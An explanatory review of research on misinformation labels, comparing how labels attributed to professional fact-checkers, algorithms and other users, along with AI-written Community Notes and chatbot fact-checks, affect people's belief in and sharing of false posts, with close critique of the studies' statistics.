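# Misinformation labels from algorithms, other users and fact-checkers: does the named source change what people believe and share?

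## What a misinformation label says, and how its source is tested

A misinformation label is a notice that a social media platform attaches to a post, warning that its content is false, misleading or disputed. Many labels also name whoever made that judgement. For years Facebook credited independent fact-checking organisations. X, formerly Twitter, credits its own users, and people there can also ask an AI chatbot whether a post is true. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* that expert checking is often accurate but too expensive to cover everything, while automated systems inherit the biases of their training data. Readers may also respond differently depending on the source. Someone who distrusts journalists may dismiss a fact-checker's verdict but accept the same verdict from another user or a machine, or readers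 may barely notice the name next to the word "false".

### The parts of a label

Suppose a photograph of a flooded airport is being shared as today's news, and the platform adds a label: "False. Independent fact-checkers reviewed this post. The photograph shows a different airport in 2017." The label has four parts, and a platform could change any one of them without changing the others.

The verdict is that the post is untrue. A verdict could also confirm a post, but this seldom happens. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a count in which "true" and "mostly true" verdicts made up 11% of the articles by the US fact-checking organisation PolitiFact and 29% of those by its counterpart Snopes. X displays a user's note only if the note marks the post as potentially misleading. "False", "disputed" and "missing context" are all warnings, but they differ greatly in strength. The labeller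 is the person, group or system that the label names as the judge, even if someone or something else made the judgement. The sentence about 2017 is an explanation, which many labels leave out.

A fact-checker label names professional or third-party fact-checkers as its source, an algorithmic label names an algorithm or AI, and a community label names other users. The community label is only a few words long and gives no reasons. A community note also comes from users, but it is a short text that explains why the post is misleading, usually with a link to a source. If people trust a community note more than a fact-checker label that gives no reasons, the explanation may account for the whole difference, regardless of the named source.

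### How platforms have used each labeller

Meta drew outside fact-checkers' attention to suspect posts on Facebook. According to PolitiFact, a partner in the programme, the fact-checkers chose which claims to look into, did original reporting from interviews, public data and primary sources, and rated the claims. When they found a post misleading or false, Meta cut its distribution and notified people who had shared it or tried to. Because the verdict came with a penalty, Facebook's record is a poor guide to the effect of the fact-checkers' name alone. Meta also used to forbid the fact-checkers to flag false posts by politicians, according to *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians* (Mantzarlis, 2026).

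In January 2021 Twitter launched Birdwatch, a scheme in which its users, experts and non-experts alike, would write notes to give context to misleading tweets (Mukhopadhyay, 2021, *Twitter launches new feature to tackle misinformation*). During the pilot the notes appeared on a separate site, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. In late 2022 the company renamed the programme Community Notes and began showing the best-rated notes directly under the posts.

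In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end third-party fact-checking, starting in the United States, and have users write notes on the model of X (Associated Press, *Meta says it will follow X, replace fact-checking with community notes*, 2025). In the month before the US midterm elections of November 2026, Mantzarlis counted between 119 and 369 visible notes a day across Facebook, Instagram and Threads; Meta reports an average of 240. Meta has since begun to extend the programme to Latin America, and says notes now reach twice as many US posts a day as fact-checks did. But notes and fact-checks don't cover the same posts. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025, compared with 20.5% for X. Meta therefore changed which posts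 get a label as well as who writes it, and a before-and-after comparison would mix the effects of the two changes.

X users also check posts by tagging Grok, the platform's AI chatbot, in a reply and asking whether the post is true. An answer typically appears within seconds. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests on X to Grok and to Perplexity, a rival AI service, between February and September 2025. Republicans leaned towards Grok and Democrats towards Perplexity. Wack and Warren examined 29,294 posts that people had asked Grok about in early 2026 and found that only 3.3% carried a visible note.

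A Grok reply is the closest thing to a fact-check under an AI's name that most X users see, but it is not quite a misinformation label. X does not attach it to the post, so readers have to come across it in the thread. It can also rate a post true rather than false, and 51.4% of Grok's plain verdicts on these posts were "true".

### How Community Notes chooses what to show

Contributors to Community Notes write notes and rate one another's as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. In the pilot, Twitter chose the note with the most "helpful" ratings. This favoured whichever side had more raters, and Mohammadi and colleagues review evidence that contributors favoured notes by people who shared their politics. Twitter replaced the count with what it calls a bridging algorithm, which Wojcik and colleagues describe in *Birdwatch* (2022).

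The algorithm places each contributor on a scale of viewpoints based on their past ratings. It discounts approval that would be expected because a rater shares the note's slant, and X displays the note only if enough approval remains from people who usually disagree with each other. A note with sixty helpful ratings, nearly all from one end of the scale, can stay hidden while a note with fifteen from both ends appears.

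Under this rule, 88% of notes are still waiting for more ratings, according to DiResta (2026) in *Briefing*. On bitterly partisan subjects, even an accurate, well-sourced and prompt note can fail. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a claim that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. California's governor and law enforcement officials disputed it, fact-checkers quickly wrote about it, and both human and AI writers submitted notes, but none of the notes cleared the rating process.

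### Who writes the notes now

AI writers have been part of the programme since 2 September 2025. Developers can run software that collects posts users have queried, drafts notes and submits them for rating. Human contributors still decide which notes appear, under the same rule as before. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run the programme at X's parent company, describe the system in detail in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026).

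AI accounts quickly came to write more than half of visible notes. In November 2025, CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reported that eight AI accounts wrote between 5 and 10% of visible notes a day. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, gave an average of 11% for all AI writers in December and about 18% for the first weeks of January. By May 2026, by Indicator's count, eight AI contributors were writing 50.3% of visible notes. The public did not yet know that X itself operated most of the busy ones. Miller and colleagues disclosed that X's own system, the Community Writer, produced 52% of the notes that readers saw in June. The latest figure, from DiResta, is that six accounts running on the Community Writer wrote 55% of all the notes that raters approved in September 2026.

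These figures are shares of visible notes. AI writers' share of all notes written is lower, because raters approve AI-written notes more often than the average human one. R Street Institute found that AI writers produced 12.7% of all notes written in March 2026, up from 0.2% the previous September. By June, the Community Writer alone accounted for 41%.

Readers can therefore be wrong about who wrote a label. A note on X appears under the name of a community, but more often than not the platform's software drafted it. According to Miller and colleagues, purple text identifies AI-written notes, but it appears on the form that raters fill in and on each note's detail page, and a reader who scrolls past the post opens neither. Readers can't identify AI contributors by name either. Mantzarlis (2025) reported in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* that the most prolific contributor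 in the autumn of 2025 was an AI bot called Zesty Walnut Grackle, a pseudonym that the platform had generated at random.

*World's First AI Community Note*, by nathanpmyoung, the developer behind the first AI-written note, separates writing a fact-check from deciding whether to display it. On X, people still decide which notes are displayed, so the name "community" describes that step accurately but describes the writing poorly. A study of community labels measures how readers respond to being told that other users made the judgement, but it cannot show whether users or software write better notes.

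### How researchers test the name

Researchers isolate the effect of a label's named source with an attribution experiment, in which only the name changes. Data from real platforms will not isolate this effect, because Facebook's fact-checks and X's notes also differ in their wording, their explanations and the posts they cover.

Researchers start with posts they know to be false, often mixed with some true ones, and show them to participants roughly as they would look in a feed. They randomly assign each participant to a group. One group sees no labels, and the others each see a label naming a different source, such as "Fact-checkers rated this post false", "Other users rated this post false" or "An algorithm rated this post false". The researchers can write these labels themselves, even if no crowd or algorithm has assessed the posts. Participants rate how true each post seems (perceived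 accuracy), how credible it seems (believability) and how likely they would be to share it (sharing intention), which may differ from what they would actually do.

Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in politics, age, trust in the media and everything else, so a difference in ratings too large to be chance must come from the labels. Keeping the verdict and wording the same narrows the cause to the named source. If one label reads "disputed" and the others read "false", or if only one links to a source, that could also explain the difference.

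Wack and Warren cite earlier work by Pennycook and colleagues in which labelling some false headlines made the unlabelled ones seem more accurate, presumably because readers took a missing label as a sign that someone had checked the headline. Comparing labelled and unlabelled posts within the same feed can therefore exaggerate the labels' effect. Using a separate control group that sees no labels avoids this problem.

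Studies include true posts because a label might just make people suspicious of everything. Researchers look at discernment, which is how well people tell true posts from false ones. If belief in both true and false posts falls by half a point, people have become more sceptical but no better at telling the two apart.

### Label effect and source difference

Such an experiment measures two things that write-ups often confuse. The label effect is how much belief in a post, or sharing of it, differs from when the same post has no label. The source difference is how much that effect varies with the labeller named.

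In a hypothetical study, 600 people rate the accuracy of a false post from 1 to 7, with 200 in each of three groups. Individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5.

| Label on the post | Mean perceived accuracy | Label effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | | |
| Fact-checker label | 3.60 | −0.40 | −0.69 to −0.11 |
| Algorithmic label | 3.75 | −0.25 | −0.54 to +0.04 |

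The standard error of the gap between any two of these groups is 1.5 × √(2/200) = 0.15, so each interval extends about 0.29 in either direction. The interval for the fact-checker label excludes zero, so its effect is statistically significant by the usual convention. The interval for the algorithmic label just includes zero, so its effect is not significant. These two results alone do not show that fact-checker labels have a larger effect than algorithmic ones.

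But nobody has compared the two labels with each other yet. The difference between the sources is 3.75 − 3.60 = 0.15, with an interval from −0.14 to +0.44, which is consistent with a true difference of zero. One label fell just inside the cut-off for significance and the other just outside it, but they differ by only one standard error. To show that label A beats label B, researchers have to test A against B directly, because it isn't enough to find that A significantly beats no label and B does not.

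The study also hasn't shown that the two names work equally well, because the same interval includes a fact-checker advantage of 0.44, which is more than the whole measured effect of the fact-checker label. The study is too small to tell. An experiment large enough to show that labels work can still be much too small to show whose name works best. With ratings this noisy, researchers need about 220 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.40, and about 1,570 per group for a gap of 0.15.

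## The case that professional fact-checkers carry the most weight

Most people who see the photograph of the flooded airport can't check it themselves, because finding the original takes time and some skill. In practice, they choose whom to trust. The argument for fact-checkers is that they are the most reasonable choice. They know how to trace a claim, outsiders can inspect their method, and they publish under their organisation's name, so a bad rating harms their reputation. Meta's fact-checking partners are certified by the International Fact-Checking Network, which stresses non-partisanship, according to *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025).

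A label that names "other users" offers no such assurance, since they could be anyone. Jia and Lee (2024), in *Journalistic interventions matter*, cite an experiment by Vraga and Bode in which a correction from an expert fact-checker reduced false beliefs but one from a fellow user did not. It is harder for fact-checkers to be more persuasive than algorithms, because people tend to see a machine's decisions as more objective and less political than a human's, a mental shortcut known as the machine heuristic. Fact-checkers will have more influence than an algorithm only if readers prefer a method they recognise to one they know nothing about. If that preference explains fact-checkers' advantage, the advantage should shrink when an algorithmic label includes the algorithm's reasons.

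### How far each name cuts intended sharing

The largest lead for fact-checkers comes from an experiment on sharing. In *Effects of Credibility Indicators on Social Media News Sharing Intent*, Yaqub, Kakhidze and colleagues (2020) showed just over 1,500 US residents 12 headlines each and asked whether they would share each article with friends on social media, and why. The headlines came from a pool of 24 true, 24 false and 24 satirical ones, according to Bikoff (2020), who described the study for Indiana University. False and satirical headlines carried one of four labels in red type, while true headlines had none. A control group saw no labels.

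The table gives the labels' exact wording and the change in intended sharing of false and satirical headlines, as reported in NYU Tandon's *Researchers find that red-flagging misinformation could slow the spread of fake news* (2020).

| Label | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Multiple fact-checking journalists dispute the credibility of this news" | −43% | −61% | −40% | −19% |
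| "Major news outlets dispute the credibility of this news" | −25% | −36% | −29% | −4.5% |
| "A majority of Americans disputes the credibility of this news" | −22% | −37% | −17% | −6.7% |
| "Computer algorithms using AI dispute the credibility of this news" | −22% | −40% | −16% | +8.1% |

Fact-checkers came first in every political group. Their lead over the AI label was similar in each, at 21 percentage points among Democrats, 24 among Independents and 27 among Republicans. The groups differed mainly in how much they heeded any label. Among Democrats, the AI label came second, ahead of the news media and the public.

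The 8.1% rise among Republicans is the study's most striking result and probably its least reliable. If the five groups were equal in size and a third of each was Republican, about 100 Republicans saw the AI label, and they gave roughly 800 answers about false or satirical headlines. If Republicans in the control group would have shared a quarter of such headlines, a rise of 8.1% is two percentage points. The standard error of the difference is also about two points, even if every answer counts as independent, so the rise could easily be due to chance. Sameer Patil, one of the researchers, said the team had not expected the rise, and other researchers ran a new test among Republicans in 2025.

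All these figures are relative cuts. If a group would otherwise share 20 of 100 such headlines, a 43% cut leaves about 11 and a 22% cut leaves about 16, so naming fact-checkers instead of AI prevents four or five more shares per hundred headlines. Bikoff writes that the labels made people "2.5 times less likely" to share, which would be a 60% cut, well above any of the four overall averages.

A strength of the design is that the researchers compared the four labels within one experiment, using the same verdict and almost the same words for each. The labels also did not significantly change the sharing of true headlines, according to *Enable people to identify science news based on retracted articles* (2023), so participants did not simply become wary of every headline.

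But the study pooled false headlines with satire, which people share for different reasons. Participants' most common reason for wanting to share a fake story was that it was funny. A label disputing a story's credibility helps readers who mistook satire for news. Readers who already knew it was a joke learn nothing from the label, though they may decide against posting something that "fact-checking journalists" appear to have condemned. Either group's decision not to share would count as a reduction in sharing, and the pooled figures don't show how much of the fact-checkers' lead came from satire.

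The label for the public is also a poor substitute for a community label. "A majority of Americans" sounds like an opinion poll and doesn't suggest that anyone looked into the story, whereas "fact-checking journalists" does. The 22% cut therefore shows how people respond to majority opinion, but gives little evidence of how they would respond to a group of users who had examined the post. A fairer comparison would use a label such as "Other users who checked this story dispute its credibility".

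Seo, Xiong and Lee (2019), in *Trust It or Not*, also measured sharing intentions and found no such lead for fact-checkers. They ran two experiments in 2018 with US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In July, participants who saw no labels were willing to share 6.5% of the false headlines, compared with 4.5% under a fact-checker label (a relative drop of 31%) and 7.9% under a plain machine-learning label (a relative rise of 22%). This resembles the pattern in Yaqub's study, but it reversed in October, when intended sharing was 24% higher with the fact-checker label than with no label and 36% lower with the machine-learning label. None of these differences was statistically significant.

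People share so few false headlines that a handful of answers can produce a large percentage change in either direction. If their groups were equal in size, Yaqub and colleagues had about twice as many people in each, and they asked each person about more headlines, so their overall figures are steadier. Their figures by party are less certain because the groups are much smaller.

### Whether people spot more false headlines

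Seo and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether labels help people tell false headlines from true ones. They presented 24 political headlines from the spring of 2018, half of them false, as Facebook posts with a picture, a publisher's name and a short description. Each participant first saw eight. In the July experiment, 552 people gave usable answers. A control group saw no labels, and everyone else saw one of three labels under the false headlines: "Disputed by Snopes.com and PolitiFact.com", "Disputed by a Machine Learning Algorithm", or the same machine-learning label followed by "with 97% Accuracy". The researchers had made up the 97% figure, and no algorithm had assessed the headlines.

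Participants rated each headline from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate", with "unsure" in the middle. Those who saw the fact-checker label judged 62% of all headlines correctly, compared with 56.2% in the control group. The share was 55% for the plain machine-learning label and 57.1% for the version with an accuracy figure. Only the fact-checker label differed significantly from the control group.

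That pattern doesn't prove that one label works better than another, as the hypothetical study in the previous section showed. Seo and colleagues compared each label only with the control group, but their figures allow a rough comparison between labels. The fact-checker label's gain of about six points has a standard error of about 2.4. By that measure, its seven-point lead over the plain machine-learning label is nearly three standard errors, so the fact-checker label probably was better in this experiment.

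The gain came from people who would otherwise have been undecided. On false headlines, the label raised correct answers from 72.6% to 79.2% and cut "unsure" answers from 21.6% to 13.8%. Answers that called a false headline true did not fall; they made up 5.8% without the label and 7.0% with it. Participants also judged more of the true headlines correctly, perhaps because seeing no label reassured them.

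Seo and colleagues also used a stricter measure of discernment called sensitivity, or d′. It compares the proportion of false headlines that a person marks as false, H, with the proportion of true headlines that the person wrongly marks as false, F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. Someone who rejects 80% of false headlines and 20% of true ones scores 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68, while someone who rejects 80% of both scores 0.

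The fact-checkers' lead is less secure on this measure. The control group scored 1.17 and the fact-checker group 1.37, a difference that just missed significance (p = 0.073). The machine-learning label scored 1.34 with the invented accuracy figure and 1.12 in its plain version. Adding two words and a number may have closed most of the gap between the machine-learning label and the fact-checker label, though the study is too small to be sure.

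The sources in the July comparison also differed in familiarity, as well as in being human or machine. Snopes and PolitiFact are well-known organisations, whereas "a Machine Learning Algorithm" doesn't identify a particular system. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have seen fact-checker labels on Facebook before. A label that named a familiar company's detection system would have been a closer match.

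In October they repeated the experiment with 624 new participants. They removed the publishers' names from the headlines, because participants in July had most often named the publisher as the main influence on their judgement. They also replaced the label that claimed 97% accuracy with one that gave reasons. The new label read "Disputed by a Machine Learning Algorithm" above a bar chart of scores, also invented, for three factors: the reliability of the source, the truthfulness of the content and the truthfulness of the picture or video.

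| Label (October 2018) | False headlines judged correctly | Sensitivity (d′) | Participants with "a lot" or "a great deal" of trust in the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 1.20 | |
| Fact-checker | 73.9% | 1.33 | 30.6% |
| Machine learning, no explanation | 73.8% | 1.26 | 7.5% |
| Machine learning, with bar chart | 78.3% | 1.41 | 11.9% |

The fact-checker label no longer had a significant effect. On false headlines it did as well as the unexplained machine-learning label, to within a tenth of a percentage point. Only the label with the bar chart significantly improved sensitivity over no label (p = 0.048). It also seems to have changed what some people believed, since those who saw it took 4.0% of false headlines to be true, compared with 8.8% in the control group.

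This fits the prediction that the fact-checkers' lead should shrink when a machine's label comes with an explanation, but two things weaken the support. The bar chart did not clearly beat the fact-checkers, since the difference between 1.41 and 1.33 is less than one standard error. The chart also included a score for the source's reliability, and the researchers had removed the publisher's name for this experiment, so the chart may have helped simply by restoring some of the information that participants had relied on most in July.

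A bigger problem for the argument is that the fact-checker label lost its effect even though the label hadn't changed. Seo and colleagues had reasoned that removing publishers' names might make readers rely on the label more, but the opposite seems to have happened. Perhaps an unfamiliar publisher and a verdict from Snopes reinforce each other, or perhaps the July result was partly luck. Either way, the label's lead disappeared in the same laboratory three months later, so it isn't strong evidence for the argument.

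None of the labels had a lasting effect on how well people judged headlines. Participants judged new, unlabeled headlines after a short questionnaire and again a week later, and those who had seen labels earlier did no better than the control group. The later session also repeated some old headlines, and people were worse at spotting false ones they had already seen, whichever label they had been given. In later experiments, some participants could not recall the label.

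### What people expect to work

Participants favour fact-checkers more consistently in their stated trust than in their judgements. In July, 40.2% of those who saw the Snopes and PolitiFact label trusted it a lot or a great deal, compared with 25% for the plain machine-learning label. In October the gap was wider, even though the two labels performed alike. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) cites Seo and colleagues for this difference in trust. It also notes that researchers have used "effectiveness" to mean different things, including trust in the information and its perceived accuracy, so a ranking on one measure may not hold on another.

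Jia and Lee's survey is the clearest evidence on people's opinions of the labels. In March 2022 they surveyed 1,003 US adults from an online panel, with quotas for gender, age, race, education and income. They explained what a fact-checking label was and showed an example. They then asked respondents how effective they thought labels from each of four sources were, and how confident they felt in them. They averaged the two answers to give each source a score from 1 to 7.

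| Source of the label | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Third-party fact-checkers | 4.24 |
| News media | 4.12 |
| Algorithms | 4.02 |
| Other users | 3.88 |

Participants rated labels from fact-checkers significantly higher than labels from algorithms (p = 0.003) or other users (p < 0.001), but not significantly higher than those from the news media. The differences were small. Fact-checkers led algorithms by about a sixth of a standard deviation and other users by about a quarter (the standard deviation of individual ratings was about 1.4). All four averages were close to 4, the midpoint of the scale. The source of the label accounted for about 1% of the variation in ratings, compared with about 6% for party, and Republicans rated every kind of label lower than Democrats did.

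The ranking is probably more certain than those tests suggest. Every respondent rated all four sources, but the analysis treated the ratings as if they came from different people. Someone who likes labels in general will tend to rate all four highly, and comparing ratings within each person would remove that variation. It might well also have shown a significant difference between algorithms and other users, where Jia and Lee report none.

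The survey measured only people's opinions about what works. Respondents did not judge any labelled posts, so the results can't show whether a fact-checker's name changed anyone's belief. Those opinions may not match a label's effect, since Seo's October participants trusted the fact-checker label far more than the bar chart, but the bar chart helped them at least as much.

Jia and Lee conclude that platforms should keep working with professional fact-checkers and not rely too heavily on automation or crowds. Their results support the narrower claim that a platform that drops fact-checkers may lose some public confidence in its labels. That loss could matter even if the replacement labels work just as well on each post. Jia and Lee also caution that partisans may have had different organisations in mind when they rated "fact checkers" and "news media".

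### When people read a whole fact-check

The algorithms in the studies so far were imaginary, but DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) used a real one in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. They took 40 political headlines, half true and half false, and asked ChatGPT about each one, "Do you think that this is likely to be true?" They then showed the headlines to 2,159 US participants, who said either whether they believed each one or whether they would share it.

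Some participants saw only the headlines, while others also saw ChatGPT's answer beneath each one or could click to reveal it. Another group saw fact-checks written by people. The researchers measured discernment as the percentage of true headlines that participants believed, or would share, minus the percentage of false ones.

Human-written checks raised participants' discernment by 18.1 percentage points in belief and 9.0 in sharing. When participants had to see ChatGPT's answers, their discernment changed by −4.5 points in belief (95% confidence interval −10.0 to +0.9) and −0.4 in sharing, and neither change was significant. This appears to be the strongest result in favour of human fact-checkers, especially as ChatGPT had correctly identified 90% of the false headlines.

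The 90% figure, however, covers only the 20 false headlines. ChatGPT called 18 of them false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it confirmed only three, wrongly called four false and was unsure about 13. In total, it judged 21 of the 40 headlines correctly, while the human checks were correct on all 40.

ChatGPT's mistakes changed what participants believed. Belief in the true headlines that it labelled false fell by 12.8 points, and belief in the false headlines that it labelled uncertain rose by 9.1 points, so participants were not simply ignoring its answers because a machine wrote them. Their general attitudes to AI also made no significant difference to the effect on discernment, which is evidence against the idea that the name "ChatGPT" was the main problem.

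The checks also differed in ways other than accuracy. Each human check began with a plain statement that the claim was true or false, then addressed the publisher's reputation and gave brief supporting details, while ChatGPT often hedged. The researchers told participants when a check came from ChatGPT, but told those who read the human checks only that they would see fact-checking information. Nobody in that group saw a fact-checker's name, so the experiment did not compare two named sources.

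DeVerna and colleagues also added the human-check group later, at the request of reviewers, and collected its data between March and June 2024, a year after the other groups. By then, some participants may have learned which stories were true. Recruitment also differed. In the sharing part of the study, 60% of people in the human-check group failed an attention test and were excluded from the analysis, compared with 50% of the control group. These differences probably can't account for an 18-point gain in belief, but they mean the gap can't be attributed to who wrote the checks.

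The human checks worked mostly by persuading people that true headlines were true. Belief in true headlines rose by 15.6 points, while belief in false ones barely changed. The apparent large advantage of human checks therefore came from an effect that warnings on false posts are not designed to have.

Results from participants who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's answers add little to the comparison. Those who opened an answer were more likely to share the headline, whether it was true or false, but they may have opened answers for stories they already liked. DeVerna and colleagues say this part of the analysis can't establish causes, and they call for a separate study of what happens when people learn whether a human or an AI wrote a fact-check.

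### The AI of 2018 to 2023

These results apply to the AI available at the time. DeVerna and colleagues collected ChatGPT's answers on a single day in January 2023, from a version of GPT-3.5 that is no longer available. That model often lacked information about recent events, which may be why it gave uncertain answers about so many true headlines. *The perils and promises of fact-checking with large language models* (Quelle and Bovet, 2024) found that GPT-4 checked claims better than GPT-3, and that models did better when they could retrieve relevant context. A current chatbot that searches the web would confirm many more true headlines, so repeating the experiment could produce quite different results even if readers had not changed.

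No algorithm made the judgements in the studies by Yaqub and Seo, so better technology would not have changed the labels. But readers may now think of something different when a label names an algorithm as its source. In 2018 "a Machine Learning Algorithm" was an abstraction to most people, and Jia and Lee's respondents rated "algorithms" eight months before ChatGPT's release. Millions of people now ask a chatbot whether a post is true. If fact-checkers led because their method was familiar and the machine's was not, that lead could have narrowed since. In some later experiments, AI labels did as well as fact-checkers' labels or better. For instance, in an exploratory analysis in *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that an AI indicator influenced people more than experts did.

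The fact-checkers' lead over other users may also be out of date. Jia and Lee ran their survey in March 2022, when only a small trial group of Twitter's US users could see notes directly under posts, so few respondents are likely to have seen one there.

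## The case that an algorithm does as well or better

Fact-checkers' expertise helps them only with readers who believe they use it fairly. Jia, Boltz and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Effects of Algorithmic vs. Community Label on Perceived Accuracy*, cite a Pew survey in which 70% of Republicans said that fact-checkers favour one side, compared with 29% of Democrats. Readers who think so can attribute a fact-checker's label on a conservative post to political bias, and can dismiss other users' labels in the same way. An algorithm has no obvious political side, so sceptical readers have one less reason to ignore its label.

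If this argument is right, algorithmic labels should have their biggest advantage over fact-checkers' labels among people who distrust journalists. They should also lose less of their effect on posts that match readers' politics, where readers most want to find fault with the labeller. Even if the two kinds of label are equally persuasive, a platform with an accurate algorithm could label far more posts than fact-checkers can.

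### COVID-19 posts by invented politicians

Jia and colleagues tested these ideas on 1,677 Americans, 868 liberals and 809 conservatives, after excluding moderates. Starting in March 2021, they showed each person 12 posts about COVID-19 on a website that looked like Twitter. The posts came from real tweets about vaccines, masks, treatments and death rates, and half were false.

The researchers chose posts with no clear political slant and attributed them to fictional candidates for Congress, whose profiles showed their politics. Each participant saw only liberal candidates or only conservative ones. The same false claim about a vaccine could therefore be politically aligned for one reader and opposing for another, so its wording can't explain differences between aligned and opposing posts.

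The control group saw no labels. Everyone else saw a notice on each false post that began "You may want to know this post's accuracy is disputed by" and ended with "a misinformation detection algorithm", "other users checking misinformation" or "third-party fact-checkers". A tutorial explained which labeller to expect. Participants then rated each post's accuracy and believability from 1 to 7. Each combination of label, reader's politics and candidate's politics had between 90 and 121 participants.

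The table gives the perceived accuracy of false posts without a label, followed by the change under each label.

| Reader and candidate | No label | Algorithm | Fact-checkers | Other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative reader, conservative candidate | 3.93 | −0.49 | −0.37 | −0.18 |
| Conservative reader, liberal candidate | 3.95 | −0.78 | −0.65 | −0.58 |
| Liberal reader, conservative candidate | 2.53 | −0.48 | −0.51 | −0.32 |
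| Liberal reader, liberal candidate | 2.81 | −0.51 | −0.60 | −0.51 |

Every label worked for liberals, whoever had written the post, and for conservatives reading liberal candidates' posts. The only change in the table that wasn't significant was the community label's effect on conservatives reading conservative candidates' posts (p = 0.73).

The fact-checker label was not significantly more effective than either of the other two labels in any of the four rows, although Jia and colleagues had predicted it would be the most effective in all of them. The only significant difference between two labels was among conservatives reading conservative posts, where the algorithmic label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.32 more than the community label did (p = 0.019).

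In the same row, the algorithm led fact-checkers by 0.13. Based on the published standard errors, the 95% interval for that gap runs roughly from a fact-checker lead of 0.08 to an algorithm lead of 0.34. "About as good as fact-checkers" is a fair summary, although the algorithm could have had a sizeable advantage that the experiment was too small to confirm.

Believability followed much the same pattern. Among conservatives reading conservative posts, it fell by 0.53 with the algorithmic label, 0.30 with the fact-checker label and a non-significant 0.23 with the community label. The algorithmic label again had a significantly larger effect than the community label (p = 0.044) but not the fact-checker label (p = 0.21). On both measures, the algorithmic label had a slightly larger effect than the fact-checker label among conservatives and a slightly smaller one among liberals.

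The results give less support to the idea that an algorithm's neutrality protects its label from partisan resistance. Among conservatives, the algorithmic label's effect on perceived accuracy was 0.29 smaller when the candidate was conservative instead of liberal. The drop was 0.28 for the fact-checker label and 0.40 for the community label. The algorithmic label had a slightly larger effect to begin with, but that effect shrank as much as the fact-checker label's. Its effect on believability shrank less, by 0.17 compared with 0.28, but that difference is smaller than one standard error.

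The algorithm's lead over the community label may also be less certain than its p-value suggests. Each participant rated six false posts, and a suspicious person tends to rate all six lower, so six ratings from one person carry less information than six from different people. Jia and colleagues say their model allowed for this, but they report 10,046 degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent observations), which is the 10,062 individual ratings minus the 16 groups. That suggests the test treated every rating as independent. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, a similar experiment, differences between people accounted for nearly half the variation in ratings. If the same was true here and the test ignored it, the standard errors should be about 1.8 times as large, and the lead of 0.32 would no longer be significant.

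Labels had a significant effect on five of the six false posts. The exception was a post warning that politicians and business leaders who required vaccination would end up hanging from lampposts. But among conservatives, the algorithm's advantage over the community label was clearly significant only when the researchers pooled all six posts.

### A different order for sharing

Among conservatives reading conservative posts, the group in which the algorithmic label did best on accuracy, the fact-checker label did best on sharing. Without a label, these participants rated their likelihood of sharing a false post at 2.65 out of 7. The fact-checker label significantly reduced this to 2.21. The algorithmic label reduced it to 2.43 and the community label to 2.63, but neither drop was significant. The difference between the fact-checker and algorithmic labels wasn't significant either (p = 0.20),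 so the safest reading is that the algorithmic label had no advantage on sharing.

No label significantly changed conservatives' willingness to share liberal candidates' posts. All three labels reduced liberals' willingness to share liberal posts. The algorithmic label produced the largest drop, 0.27, but the other two were within 0.07 of it. Only the fact-checker label significantly reduced liberals' willingness to share conservative posts, by 0.20.

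Liberals' likelihood of commenting on conservative candidates' false posts also rose by 0.33 with the fact-checker label and 0.24 with the community label, but by a non-significant 0.09 with the algorithmic label. Perhaps they wanted to point out that a politician they opposed had been caught posting something false. If the same happened on a real platform, an algorithmic label might lead to fewer arguments than the other two.

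### How neutral the algorithm seemed

After seeing the posts, participants rated how much they agreed that the label they had seen was politically unbiased and that it was objective. The table gives the average ratings in that order, again on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Reader and candidate | Algorithm | Fact-checkers | Other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative reader, conservative candidate | 3.76 / 4.32 | 3.20 / 3.89 | 3.22 / 3.64 |
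| Conservative reader, liberal candidate | 3.73 / 4.20 | 3.49 / 3.80 | 3.32 / 3.94 |
| Liberal reader, conservative candidate | 4.92 / 5.09 | 5.20 / 5.21 | 4.69 / 4.74 |
| Liberal reader, liberal candidate | 5.28 / 5.05 | 4.99 / 4.88 | 4.62 / 4.65 |

As the argument predicts, conservatives rated the algorithmic label as less biased and more objective than the other two. But they still rated it below the scale's midpoint of 4 for being "politically unbiased", so they seem to have thought it was biased too, only less than the others. Liberals rated every label well above the midpoint. They rated fact-checkers as less biased than the algorithm when the posts came from conservatives, and the reverse when the posts came from liberals.

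These ratings fit the machine heuristic, though Jia and colleagues also suggest that conservatives may simply have distrusted other users. Participants could hover over a label to read about the labeller, and the text for the community label referred to "our designated users", which sounds like a panel chosen by the platform. Conservatives who thought of social media companies as liberal could have seen the panel as an extension of the company.

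The text for the algorithm is a bigger problem for the comparison with fact-checkers. It began, "We worked with third-party fact-checkers to develop an algorithm." The two labels may have performed equally well partly because both seemed to rely on fact-checkers' expertise. The algorithm's text also said that it detected misinformation "quickly and accurately", whereas the fact-checkers' text presented accuracy only as a goal.

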